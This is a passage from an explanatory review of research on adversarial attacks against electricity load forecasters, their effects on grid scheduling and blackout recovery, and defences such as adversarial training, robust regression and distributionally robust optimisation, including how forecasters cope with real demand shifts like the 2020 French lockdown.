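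## How much load-forecast error does adversarial training prevent?

The value of a defence depends on how much harm an attack does without it. Most studies of attacks on load forecasting falsify the weather inputs. Demand depends strongly on temperature. Grid operators mostly get temperature forecasts from outside services over the internet, so an attacker can alter the forecasts without entering the control centre.

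### How far false temperatures move a forecast

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, trained three neural networks to predict Switzerland's national demand a day ahead. They used hourly demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel and other cities, then altered the temperatures by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C). They tested two black-box attackers. One developed its attack on a substitute network, and the other sent trial inputs to the real forecasting model and observed its predictions.

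| Network | MAPE on clean data | MAPE, attacker with a substitute | MAPE, attacker with trial access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward (takes all hours at once) | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent (takes the hours in order) | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (recurrent, with a longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The attacks multiplied the error by six to eight. The networks took in forecast temperatures instead of measured ones, so their error without an attack already includes the effect of ordinary weather forecast errors, which can be a few degrees. Changing the temperatures by only 1 °F moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, and changing them by 5 °F moved it by more than 1,200. National demand normally lies between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

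Keeping the forecaster secret gave little protection. Against the recurrent network, the attacker with trial access did about as much harm as a white-box attacker. Such access is plausible because some companies sell forecasting as a service. The attack using a substitute was easier than it would be in practice, because the substitute was trained on exactly the same data as the real forecaster. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training it on less or different data could weaken the attack.

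### What a wrong forecast does to the grid

Large generators can take hours to start, so operators use the day-ahead forecast to decide which ones to run, a step called unit commitment. On the day, they divide the actual demand among the running generators, which is called economic dispatch. Chen and colleagues simulated both steps for a system with seven generators, a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts and a reserve of 3 percent of forecast demand.

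When forecasts were too high, small temperature changes mostly added the expense of starting extra generators. Larger ones sometimes led to a completely different schedule, and on some days the extra cost reached four or five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. That is roughly a fifth of the cost of a normal day, which is about $1.7 million at that rate.

Forecasts that were too low led to load shedding, in which the operator cuts off some customers to balance supply and demand. Over ten simulated weeks with temperature changes of up to 4 °F, load shedding occurred on 27 percent of days with the substitute-based attack and 31 percent with the other attack. On 86 to 90 percent of days, the running generators could not raise their output fast enough to follow demand. In one case, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and midday demand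 then exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. A 3 percent reserve on a forecast of 8,000 megawatts would cover only 240 megawatts of that excess.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a real grid, because the simulated operator sets the schedule a day ahead and cannot correct it. Real operators update their forecasts during the day, start fast generators and buy power from neighbours. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often generators failed to keep up with demand when forecasts were not attacked, so some of the failures may have had nothing to do with the attack. However, the simulation ignored the limits on transmission lines, which could make the consequences worse.

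Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) added those limits in a follow-up study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*. They applied the Swiss data to a 14-bus test grid with more than one and a half times the capacity needed for the yearly peak. With unaltered forecasts, no load shedding occurred. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could change the temperature data by 5 °F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days, and falsifying the forecast for one bus was enough on more than 40 days. Attackers who chose buses at random had to falsify forecasts for more of them to get the same effect. The spare capacity did not prevent the load shedding because generators that had not been started could not supply power in time.

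### Restoring power after a blackout

A forecast error that would hardly matter on a normal day can be serious during recovery from a blackout. Crews reconnect customers in stages, and at each stage the available generators must match the load that comes back. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated such a recovery on a local network of 123 buses, divided into four microgrids that recover separately. Their attack altered a few weather values in the forecasts for seven buses.

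One microgrid recovered fully. Another failed at its second stage after the attacker changed only four weather values, which left 81 percent of its load without power. The other two failed at their third stage. One had 22 percent of its load without power after the attacker changed six values, and the other had 1 percent without power after eight changes.

The failures came from the inverters, the electronic devices that connect sources such as solar panels and batteries to the network. Most inverters in the simulation deliver a fixed, planned output, while a few "grid-forming" ones make up any difference between the planned load and the real one. After the first stage, the simulation limits how quickly those few can change their output. In the worst-hit microgrid, they could not make up the difference between 2,822 and 2,844 kilowatts at the second stage, although they had handled a difference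 of 21 kilowatts at the first.

An error of less than 1 percent therefore stopped the recovery, but this result reflects the strictness of the test as much as the danger. A stage counts as failed if no permitted generator setting can supply the whole load. A crew in the same position could leave one building disconnected and carry on, so the 81 percent figure doesn't reliably indicate how many customers would stay without power, or for how long.

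The attack would be hard to notice in the plan, because false and genuine forecasts led to the same switching order. Chao and colleagues recommend letting the fixed-output inverters carry more of the load early, so the grid-forming ones have more spare output later. This would also help against ordinary forecast errors, and it works with any forecaster.

In their tests, altering the ten most influential weather values raised the forecast error more than the standard gradient attack did with 72 values, by an average factor of 2.4 for an LSTM and 3.4 for a network that combined an LSTM with another design. Training a defence on fixed templates could easily miss those few values.

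Researchers have not yet connected these simulations to the main defence studies. The three adversarial training experiments described below measure forecast errors but don't use the defended forecasts to schedule generators, so they cannot show how much load shedding the training would prevent.

### Training on altered load records

Tang and colleagues attacked past demand data instead of weather data. Their network uses the previous week's 168 hourly loads to predict the next day's average load. They trained it on 2004 and 2005 data from one zone of the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012 (GEFCom2012) and tested it on 2006 data. With no attack or defence, MAPE was 7.6 percent.

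With fixed templates, the defender must choose their severity, and that choice has a large effect on clean error. For the results in this table, the training program multiplied the most recent hourly loads by a constant and left the correct answer unchanged.

| Hours altered in training, out of 168 | Clean MAPE, loads raised by 20% | Clean MAPE, loads doubled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 7.6% |
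| 2 | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 13.0% |
| 6 | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 24.6% |

When ten hours of data are doubled in training, the defence more than triples the forecast error on unattacked data. The likely reason is that the latest hours are the most useful for predicting tomorrow's load. Tang and colleagues found that attacks on recent hours did much more harm than attacks on earlier ones, which means the network's forecasts depend heavily on recent hours. Training with those hours doubled reduces this dependence, so the forecasts are less accurate when the data are correct.

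Tang and colleagues therefore accepted only settings with a clean MAPE below 10 percent, and for this template they chose to double two hours of readings. They tested the network against all three templates, including attacks that doubled the readings for a whole day. The defended network had a lower error than the undefended one under strong attacks and a slightly higher error under weak attacks or none. Settings with a clean MAPE of 15 or 21 percent did even better against strong attacks but worse against weak ones. The errors under attack appear only in charts, so the study gives no figure for the error prevented.

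As a rough calculation, suppose adversarial training lowers the error by 20 percentage points on a day with an attack and raises it by 2.2 points on every other day. It then lowers the average error only if attacks happen on more than 2.2 / 22.2 of all days, or about one day in ten. For future work, Tang and colleagues suggest using the defended network only after an anomaly detector has raised an alarm. That would avoid most of the added error on days without attacks, but the grid would rely on the undefended network whenever the detector missed an attack.

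The choice of settings also makes the results somewhat optimistic. The procedure rejects settings based on their clean error on the 2006 test data, then picks the winner by its error on attacked versions of the same data. A utility choosing a model at the end of 2005 would not have had that data. Holding back the last months of 2005 to choose the settings would have fixed this problem. The bias may well be small, since the errors change smoothly from one setting to the next, but the procedure also tunes the defence to the same attacks later used to test it.

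### Training on missing weather

Xu and Teng trained their forecaster against attackers who block some or all of its six weather inputs. The forecaster takes no past demand as input. Its training and test data cover four years of hourly demand in one metropolitan area.

The harm from a blocked value depends partly on what the operator's software puts in its place. Xu and Teng rescaled each weather input to run from 0 to 1, so replacing a missing temperature with zero gives the network the lowest temperature in the data. Replacing it with the average changed the forecasts less. An operator can switch to the average without retraining anything, and a figure from a second weather service would probably be better.

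An attacker free to block all six inputs usually did the most harm by blocking only three, because losing one input can cancel the effect of losing another. When the aim was to lower the forecast, the kind of error that leads to load shedding, blocking inputs consistently had a larger effect than falsifying them.

After adversarial training, the median shift in the forecast under attack fell by more than half. The clean test MAPE rose from 6.07 percent to 6.88 percent when the training filled gaps with averages, and to 6.95 percent, a relative increase of about 14 percent, when it used zeros. Training with zeros appears to be the better choice, because it added only 0.07 percentage points more clean error than training with averages and gave more protection, even in tests where the software filled gaps with averages.

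However, the size of the shift is an incomplete measure of protection, because Xu and Teng compare each attacked forecast with the same network's forecast on clean data, not with actual demand. A network that ignored the weather would show no shift under this attack, but it would miss the effect of every cold spell on demand. The defended network's higher error on clean data suggests that it has learned to rely less on the weather. A smaller shift is still useful, but the error against actual demand may have fallen by less than half. The median also doesn't show how the network performs in the worst hours, when an operator most needs protection.

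Xu and Teng also randomly assigned 80 percent of the hours to training and 20 percent to testing, so about 96 percent of the test hours had at least one neighbouring hour in the training data. They then kept the weights that did best on the test data. Both choices make the errors look too low for the defended and undefended networks alike, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either error alone. Only a test on later months could show whether the error that adversarial training adds on clean data would stay below one percentage point.

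### Training within a detector's limits

Anand and Pappas's experiment on electricity data does not show how much error their training prevents. They forecast a single customer's hourly consumption 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. On clean data, the undefended forecaster had a MAPE of 6.53 percent and a mean absolute error of 48.2 kilowatts. After further training on attacked data, the mean absolute error on clean data fell to 46.4 kilowatts.

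Under attack, the defended forecaster's error was 225 kilowatts, almost five times as high. Anand and Pappas don't report the undefended forecaster's error under attack, so the two can't be compared. The 10 percent improvement they claim is between two defended forecasters, whose errors per unit of attack size were 0.35 and 0.39. The forecaster that scored 0.35 had the higher absolute error, 225 kilowatts against 154, because it faced a larger attack.

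Their appendix does compare defended and undefended forecasters under attack, but on other kinds of data. The figures are mean absolute errors in each dataset's own units.

| Data | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

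Error under attack was lower after adversarial training in all three cases, by 5 percent for traffic, 16 percent for river flow and 3 percent for births. But most of the gain for river flow and births did not come from resistance to attack. The defended river forecaster was much more accurate on clean data, and the attack added more error to it (2.75) than to the undefended one (1.44). For births, the attack added about one unit of error to each forecaster. Some of the improvement may have come simply from the extra training that the defended forecasters received. Anand and Pappas do not report a comparison with forecasters given the same amount of extra training on clean data, which would have shown how much.

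Traffic is the only case in which the attack did serious damage and adversarial training reduced it. In that case, training removed about 8 percent of the error the attack had added, but raised the error on clean data by about 6 percent. This benefit is small, and the study does not show whether it would be larger for electricity demand.

Anand and Pappas also examine how a forecaster's design affects its sensitivity to false readings. Their type of model updates an internal memory every hour, and a false reading stays in that memory for some time. If each update multiplies the remaining effect by 1.05, a false reading at the start of an 84-hour input window has grown about 60-fold by the end, while a factor of 0.95 leaves only about 1 percent of the effect. The effect also continues to grow or shrink over the hours being forecast, because the model uses its own predictions as inputs. In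 a small experiment on an artificial signal, the error under attack grew with both the length of the input window and the number of steps forecast. Checking this factor after training, and using a shorter window if it exceeds 1, is a simple precaution that requires no adversarial examples.

### Attackers who cannot see the model

An attacker who doesn't know a forecaster's weights may still do more harm than a badly run white-box attack. Anand and Pappas built an attack that needs no gradients, only the forecaster's inputs, a good estimate of the values it should predict, and the alarm threshold. It works because this type of forecaster's output changes almost in proportion to small changes in its inputs, so the attacker can calculate how far the inputs can move before the alarm sounds.

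On the electricity data, this attack caused errors similar to those of PGD with small and moderate step sizes. On the three other datasets, it always caused larger errors than PGD. On the births data, the error was 922 under the new attack and 380 under PGD, compared with 379 with no attack.

This attacker had the true future values, which no real attacker would have, although last week's demand is often a good substitute. PGD may also have been too weak a test, which is a more serious concern. If it misses harmful changes that a simpler method finds, a model's resistance to it is weak evidence of robustness. Anand and Pappas report the simpler attack on these three datasets only for undefended forecasters, so whether adversarial training helps against it is unknown.

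### Bayesian forecasters and robust regression

Other defences change the model instead of training it on attacks. A Bayesian neural network keeps a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the forecasts of many networks drawn from those ranges. A false input that misleads one network may not mislead the others, and a wide spread in their forecasts can warn an operator that something is unusual. Zhou, Ding, Wen and Wang applied this idea to load forecasting in 2022. Xu and Teng say their method guarantees a forecaster's robustness, while Chao and colleagues describe it as a Bayesian form of adversarial training.

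"Guarantee" is a strong word here, because averaging does not by itself prove that every change within a stated set is harmless. Networks drawn from the same ranges are also closely related, so an input that corrupts one network's output may well corrupt the others'.

Robust regression deals with a different problem, false values in the historical data used to fit the model. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) tested existing forecasters in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*. Hong (2018) later summarised the result in *Robust regression models for load forecasting*, writing that four representative models "easily fail". Ordinary regression is vulnerable because it minimises squared errors, which gives extreme values great influence.

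Suppose a load is read five times, with four accurate readings of 98, 100, 101 and 102 megawatts and a false one of 200. The value that minimises the squared errors is the mean, 120.2. The value that minimises the absolute errors is the median, 101, which the false reading barely affects. Another approach, iteratively reweighted least squares, fits the model, gives less weight to the readings that fit badly, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Luo, Hong and Fang proposed two versions of it.

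These methods depend on most of the data being genuine. If three of the five readings were a false 200, the median would also be 200, and reweighting could discard the genuine readings. Tang and colleagues also object that robust methods mostly look for extremely high or low values, which a careful attacker avoids. Xu and Teng point out that Luo, Hong and Fang's attacks were not designed against the particular forecasting model, so they are a milder test than adversarial examples.

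Researchers have since tried to separate genuine readings from false ones more precisely. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, calculate a weight for each observation based on its relative importance. Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression*, drop observations according to how badly they fit. All five researchers on the 2022 paper had also worked on the adversarial training study by Tang and colleagues.

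Robust regression has to drop enough observations to remove false data while keeping enough to learn from. *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks* (2023) reports that methods which set this balance from the data generally perform much better than those with a fixed setting. Robust regression protects a model during fitting, but even a perfectly fitted model will give a wrong forecast if someone falsifies tomorrow's temperature. Adversarial training can complement robust regression by protecting the model when it is used.

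### Large pretrained forecasters

Time-series foundation models raise the same problem on a larger scale. These networks train on large collections of data from many fields and can then forecast a new series with little or no extra training. A utility that uses one may avoid building its own forecaster, but if the developer has published the model's weights, an attacker can download and study them.

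*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready* (2025) attacks six such models, including TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, with a gradient method and one that relies on trial inputs. It leaves the models' published weights unchanged, so it measures how vulnerable they are as released, not whether adversarial training would help. Results from small load forecasters are a weak guide to whether it would, because the benefit of adversarial training depends heavily on a network's size.

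### The results side by side

The adversarial training studies measure different things, so their results can't be meaningfully averaged. Xu and Teng provide the clearest evidence that adversarial training helps on load data, in their case against an attack that blocks weather inputs. Falsified temperatures did the most damage in the Swiss simulations, but none of these studies measures how much of the resulting error adversarial training would remove.

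| Study | Data | Attack | Clean cost | Error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GEFCom2012, one zone, daily average load | Past loads altered by fixed templates | MAPE up from 7.6% to 9.8% | Lower error under strong attacks, slightly higher under weak ones; no figures stated |
| Xu and Teng | Four years of hourly load in one metropolitan area | Up to six weather inputs blocked | MAPE up from 6.07% to 6.88–6.95% | Median forecast shift down by more than half; error against actual demand not given |
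| Anand and Pappas, electricity | One customer's hourly consumption | False readings below an alarm threshold | None; mean absolute error down from 48.2 to 46.4 kW | Unknown, as the undefended forecaster has no attacked error |
| Anand and Pappas, other data | Traffic, river flow, births | False readings below an alarm threshold | Error up 6% for traffic; down 31% for river flow and 3% for births | Attacked error down by 5%, 16% and 3% |

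## Do robust forecasters cope when electricity demand itself changes?

Adversarial training reduces the harm from false inputs partly by making a forecaster depend less on inputs an attacker could alter, such as the latest hours of demand in Tang and colleagues' experiment. But a real change in demand also appears first in those hours, so a forecaster that gives them little weight responds slowly when customers start using more or less electricity.

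In an invented example, demand at a certain hour has been 1,000 megawatts for weeks, but recent readings have fallen to 850. Two forecasters each take a weighted average of the recent readings and the usual level. One gives the recent readings a weight of 0.8 and predicts 0.8 × 850 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 880 megawatts. The other gives them a weight of 0.4 and predicts 940.

| Weight on recent readings | Forecast | Error if the fall is real | Error if the fall is false |
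|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 880 MW | 30 MW | 120 MW |
| 0.4 | 940 MW | 90 MW | 60 MW |

For any weight w, the two errors are 150(1 − w) and 150w. They add up to 150, so reducing one increases the other. If a share q of such falls are false, the weight that minimises the average squared error is 1 − q, so 0.4 is best only if 60 percent of them are false. Utilities see far more holidays, storms and factory closures than attacks, so a low weight, like that of the more cautious of the two linear forecasters described earlier, makes sense only where rare large errors do disproportionate harm.

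Evidence from outside the readings can resolve the conflict. Generation has to match demand, so a false figure for a whole grid's demand would soon differ from the output metered at the power stations. There are fewer such checks for a single district or customer.

### How far demand has shifted

The best-measured case is the French lockdown of spring 2020. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) studied a generalized additive model (GAM), the kind of model that EDF, the main French electricity provider, relies on. A GAM adds up separate smooth curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs. Trained on data from 2012 to August 2019, the model had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 1.39 percent in the months before the lockdown and 4.83 percent in the lockdown's first month. These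 figures exclude weather-forecast error because the model received the actual temperatures.

The model kept overpredicting demand even though its inputs included demand from the day before and the week before. It had learned how demand usually changes from one day of the week to the next, but during the lockdown every day came to resemble a Saturday.

Longer forecasts can fail in the opposite direction. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024), year-ahead forecasts that started during the lockdown carried its low demand forward and stayed too low long after demand had recovered. The paper estimates that the lockdown reduced demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 gigawatts in Germany.

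*Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung, 2025) describes smaller shifts in Alberta, Canada, using hourly data for 42 areas from 2011 to 2023. The pandemic lowered demand abruptly in several regions in May 2020. In May 2023, mainly because of wildfires, demand fell by 5.2 percent in the Northwest region and 4.0 percent in the Central region. Rooftop solar had a much weaker effect. Around Calgary, it slightly outweighed population growth, and grid demand fell by 0.3 percent.

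Two other findings from Alberta show how easily a real change in load could be mistaken for false data. In one southern area, measured load fell by 6.5 percent, but almost all of the drop came from new generators on customers' own sites. Underlying demand fell by about 0.5 percent. In two other areas, customers respond so strongly to prices that their average demand drops by up to 30 percent shortly before a price peak. A rule that treated any sudden 15 percent fall as suspicious would regularly raise false alarms there.

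So far, the growth of data centres has mostly affected long-range planning. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey raised its forecast of US data-centre capacity through 2030 twice in 2024, and warns that planners may count the same project in several places. Short-term forecasting is difficult because a data centre running AI workloads switches between very different levels and patterns of use, as *Regime-Adaptive Weighted Ensemble Learning for Computing-Driven Dynamic Load Forecasting* (2026) explains. No study yet seems to have measured how much this switching adds to a grid's day-ahead forecast error.

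### Updating a forecaster while it is in use

Obst and colleagues tested several ways to adapt the French model. One is the Kalman filter, which corrects an estimate after each new reading. For a single quantity the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate), with K = P / (P + σ²)

Here P is the variance of the current estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the readings. K, the weight from the invented example, is 0.8 when P is four times σ² and 0.4 when P is two-thirds of σ². Engineers also set a variance, Q, for how much the true value may drift between readings. A larger Q keeps P high, so the filter responds faster. The French version leaves the model's curves unchanged and adjusts only the ten multipliers that scale them.

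| Method | MAPE before lockdown | MAPE, 16 March–15 April | MAPE, 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter assuming no drift | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter assuming steady drift | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Same filter, with a break declared on 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM fine-tuned on recent data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted mix of forecasters | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

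The filter that assumed steady drift was slightly more accurate than the fixed model even before the lockdown, so adapting need not reduce accuracy in quiet times. But the best results from a single model relied on human knowledge to declare a break, which means telling the filter, on a chosen date, that its old estimates have become very uncertain. This raises K sharply, so false readings would have the most influence in the days just after the break.

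Two of the team's ideas used information that French meters could not supply. Italy had locked down a week before France, so the team applied the changes seen in Italian demand to the French model. On the first two days, this gave a root mean square error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the fixed model. The benefit didn't last, because Italian demand recovered sooner. The team also added a forecaster that treated every day as a Saturday. Its MAPE was 6.09 percent, worse than the fixed model's, but it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much. Adding it to the mix lowered the mix's MAPE in the first month from 3.01 to 2.54 percent.

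Adaptation also helped with local loads, which are harder to predict than a national total. In *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023), the median error during the first lockdown was 11.1 percent for a mix of fixed GAMs and 6.9 percent for a mix that used Kalman filters. In the rest of 2020, the median errors were 7.8 and 5.4 percent.

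### Detecting the change first

A program can also retrain the model only when it finds evidence of drift. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm that divides a series into segments by minimising the sum of squared differences between each value and its segment's mean, plus a fixed penalty for each division.

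Suppose six readings are 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 850, 850 and 850. Treated as one segment, they have a mean of 925 and each differs from it by 75, so the squared errors total 6 × 75² = 33,750. Dividing the series in the middle removes this error but adds a penalty. If the penalty is 10,000, the total is lower and the algorithm marks a change. If only the third reading is 850, the squared errors of the undivided series total 18,750. Isolating that reading takes two divisions, with penalties totaling 20,000, so the algorithm marks nothing. A brief error therefore does not trigger retraining, but an attacker who keeps up the false readings produces the same pattern as a real change.

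Pawar and colleagues look for changes in the model's inputs, discard all training data from before the last change, and retrain on the rest. On hourly electricity use from an office building in California, this cut a neural network's mean absolute error by up to 44 percent compared with training on the whole period. A grid would probably gain less, because its total demand averages out the habits of many buildings. Discarding old data also has a drawback for a grid, since a change detected in spring would remove last winter from the training data.

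### Learning from a few similar days

Extreme weather leaves little time for retraining and few past examples to retrain on, so few-shot methods try to adapt from a handful of cases. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, train a network to score how relevant each past example is to the day it must predict. The scores become weights that add up to 1, and the forecast draws mostly on the examples with the highest weights. The network's parameters don't change as it adapts, and it gives a range of likely demand as well as a single figure.

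The method was tested on days whose demand curve differed by more than three standard deviations from those of the surrounding two weeks. The abstract reports a mean squared error 22 percent below the strongest alternative, but the detailed results show at best a small gain over older few-shot methods. On data from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, the error was 0.95 against 0.99, a gap smaller than the stated uncertainty of either figure. On a second North American dataset it was 0.10 against 0.11, which is less than a 22 percent reduction even allowing for rounding.

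### One model for many areas

A global model is trained on data from many areas, so data from an area that has had a wildfire can improve forecasts for one that never has. Ahmadi and colleagues compared this approach with training one model per area for forecasts one hour ahead, separating areas with drifting demand from stable ones. The figures are mean absolute errors as a percentage of each area's maximum load.

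| Model | Drifting areas, separate models | Drifting areas, one global model |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | 2.33% | 2.38% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 2.66% | 2.64% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 2.67% | 2.61% |

Pooling the data changed the error by about 2 percent at most, and it made the linear model slightly worse. The type of model mattered more, with the separate linear models having an error about 13 percent lower than the tree models. A linear model can extrapolate, but a decision tree averages demand values from its training data, so it cannot predict a level outside the range it has seen.

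However, Ahmadi and colleagues noticed that their models tended to repeat the latest reading instead of learning longer patterns. In the invented example, this would be a weight close to 1. Such a weight handles real drift well an hour ahead, but it would pass a false reading into the forecast almost unchanged.

### Training for a shifted distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares a model for change before it happens. Its goal looks like that of adversarial training:

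min over θ of [ max over P in B of E_P[ L(θ, x, y) ] ]

The inner search in adversarial training changes each example separately, within the same limits. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead changes P, the distribution that all the examples come from, choosing it from B, the set of distributions close enough to the training data. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) connects the two by studying an adversary who shifts the whole test distribution within a fixed distance.

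The search's options depend on how engineers measure that distance. Under one common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the search can make some training examples more common and others rarer. Suppose 95 of 100 training days are ordinary, with a loss of 1 each, and five are heatwave days with a loss of 9. The average loss is 1.4. If the permitted set allows heatwaves to make up to 20 percent of days, the worst average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, and improving the heatwave forecasts lowers this figure much more than it lowers the ordinary average. But reweighting cannot produce a kind of day that is missing from the data, such as a first lockdown.

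The Wasserstein distance measures how far examples have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. With that average limited to 10 megawatts, distributionally robust optimization could move one day in ten by 100 megawatts and leave the others unchanged, while adversarial training with a limit of 10 megawatts could move every day by at most 10. Outside forecasting, *Stochastic Optimal Power Flow Based on Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) uses the same approach to choose generator settings that hold up under the worst plausible distribution of forecast errors.

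Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, compared several versions on forecasting carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour, which depends on the mix of power stations running. They trained the forecaster on data from one Californian region in 2023 and 2024 and tested it on 14 other combinations of year and region, including Texas, Queensland and Great Britain. Their own version uses a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic artificial data. The search adjusts this model to produce series that are harder to forecast, while limiting how far they depart from the real ones.

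| Training method | Average squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | – |
| Wasserstein DRO, solved as adversarial training | 0.0342 | 24% |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 36% |
| Extra training on generated data, no worst-case search | 0.0271 | 40% |
| DRO with the diffusion model | 0.0163 | 64% |

Adversarial training helped against natural change here, though less than any other method. It helped most where the change was small. Its error was 60 percent lower than ordinary training's for the same Californian region in 2022, but only 7 to 18 percent lower in Queensland. Training on realistic artificial data alone worked better than either standard form of DRO, so the realism of the altered data may matter as much as the search for the worst case.

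These results come from a single paper that tests its own method. The training set had only 438 sequences, so some of the gains may reflect reduced overfitting. Carbon intensity also changes for different reasons than demand does. The experiment is good evidence that DRO is worth testing on load data, but it does not show how much DRO would reduce load-forecast error.

### Does adversarial training help or hurt when the data shift?

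Research on classifiers suggests that adversarial training can either help or hurt when the data changes. This research distinguishes core features, which determine the right answer everywhere, from spurious features, which only accompany it in the training data. For example, if most water birds in the training photographs appear over water, the background is a spurious feature. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarial training can make image models rely more on spurious features, so they do worse when those features no longer accompany the right answer.

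In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) used theory and artificial data to work out when this happens. When each input could change by at most a fixed amount, adversarial training reduced reliance on the spurious feature if that feature was only moderately correlated with the answer. If the correlation was very strong, the training helped only when the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. In many other cases the harm remained.

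During the French lockdown, the day of the week behaved like a spurious feature, because demand stopped following its usual weekly pattern. This is a particular concern for Xu and Teng's defence, which blocks weather inputs during training but never the calendar, and so probably makes the network rely more on the calendar. Their forecaster also doesn't take past demand as an input, so none of its inputs would reflect a lockdown until someone retrained it.

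Other training precautions may not help with a shift either. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) tested learned models that choose generator settings on a 118-bus grid. When demand became more variable than in training, the typical error measure doubled or tripled, and it grew even more when demand rose overall. After that rise, models trained with penalties for breaking the laws of power flow violated limits about as badly as an ordinary neural network.

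No study appears to have tested the same load forecaster under both a deliberate attack and a natural change in demand. Ahmadi and colleagues leave attacks on their own models to future work. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) comes closest, but it tests a learned controller for a local network, which it exposes to white-box and black-box attacks and to artificial load surges and losses of solar output. A similar test of forecasters would be easy to set up, because French demand data are public. Researchers could train a forecaster adversarially on the years before 2020, then measure its error under attack and during the lockdown.

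### When false data enter through the updates

Automatic updating exposes a forecaster to data poisoning while it is in use. If someone falsifies the readings, the updating program adjusts the model to fit them, as it would if demand had really changed. The forecasts soon match the false readings, so the measured error is small.

Rejecting readings that differ too much from the forecast does not stop small false changes from adding up. Suppose a program discards any reading more than 5 percent away from the forecast and otherwise moves the forecast halfway towards the reading. If each day's reading is 4 percent below the current forecast, the program accepts it and lowers the forecast by 2 percent. After ten days, a forecast of 1,000 megawatts has fallen to about 817.

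Drift detection can worsen the damage from false data. Pawar and colleagues' program discards everything before the last detected change, so a convincing false change would make it throw away the genuine history and train on the false data alone. Few-shot methods could give most of the weight to a false record that resembles the day ahead.

One safeguard is to test each update before accepting it. In *Adaptive Online Learning with LSTM Networks for Energy Price Prediction*, Salihoglu, Ahmed and Asadi (2025) update a temporary copy of the model on new data and keep it only if it lowers the error on a separate validation set by more than a threshold. On Californian electricity prices, this reduced the mean squared error by 23.0 percent and the mean absolute error by 3.4 percent compared with a model that was never updated. Since the squared error fell much further, most of the improvement probably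 came from reducing the largest errors.

Salihoglu and colleagues designed the rule to keep out noise and short-lived anomalies, and it would be less reliable against a patient attacker. If the validation data come from before the change, the rule rejects readings of 850 megawatts, whether false or real. If the data come from after the change, they may be false too, and the rule accepts both false and real readings.

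Robust regression can help protect the load history used for each update. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests a new version on load histories in which a random share of the values is too high or too low. Such errors are easier to handle than gradual, consistent falsification.

A utility could also keep an old copy of the model that receives no updates and compare its forecasts with the current model's. In the ten-day example, the two would differ by more than 5 percent by the third day. A real change in demand would also make them differ, so staff could not identify an attack from the comparison alone, but they could use it to decide when to check the readings against power-station meters or a second weather service before accepting further updates. Obst and colleagues' mix already runs fixed and adaptive forecasters side by side,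 so a utility using it could make the comparison without building another model.

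## Can adversarial training make false-data detectors hard to evade?

An operator who sees a sudden fall in demand needs to tell whether the readings are genuine. The residual test cannot detect false readings that are consistent with one another, as they are when the change has the form a = Hc. Protecting enough meters would rule out such changes, and phasor measurement units, which time their readings by GPS, would make them harder to carry out. Both remedies require new equipment or extra work at many sites. A learned detector is usually software that a utility can run in its existing control centre, which Li and colleagues count as one of its advantages.

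### What a learned detector adds to the residual test

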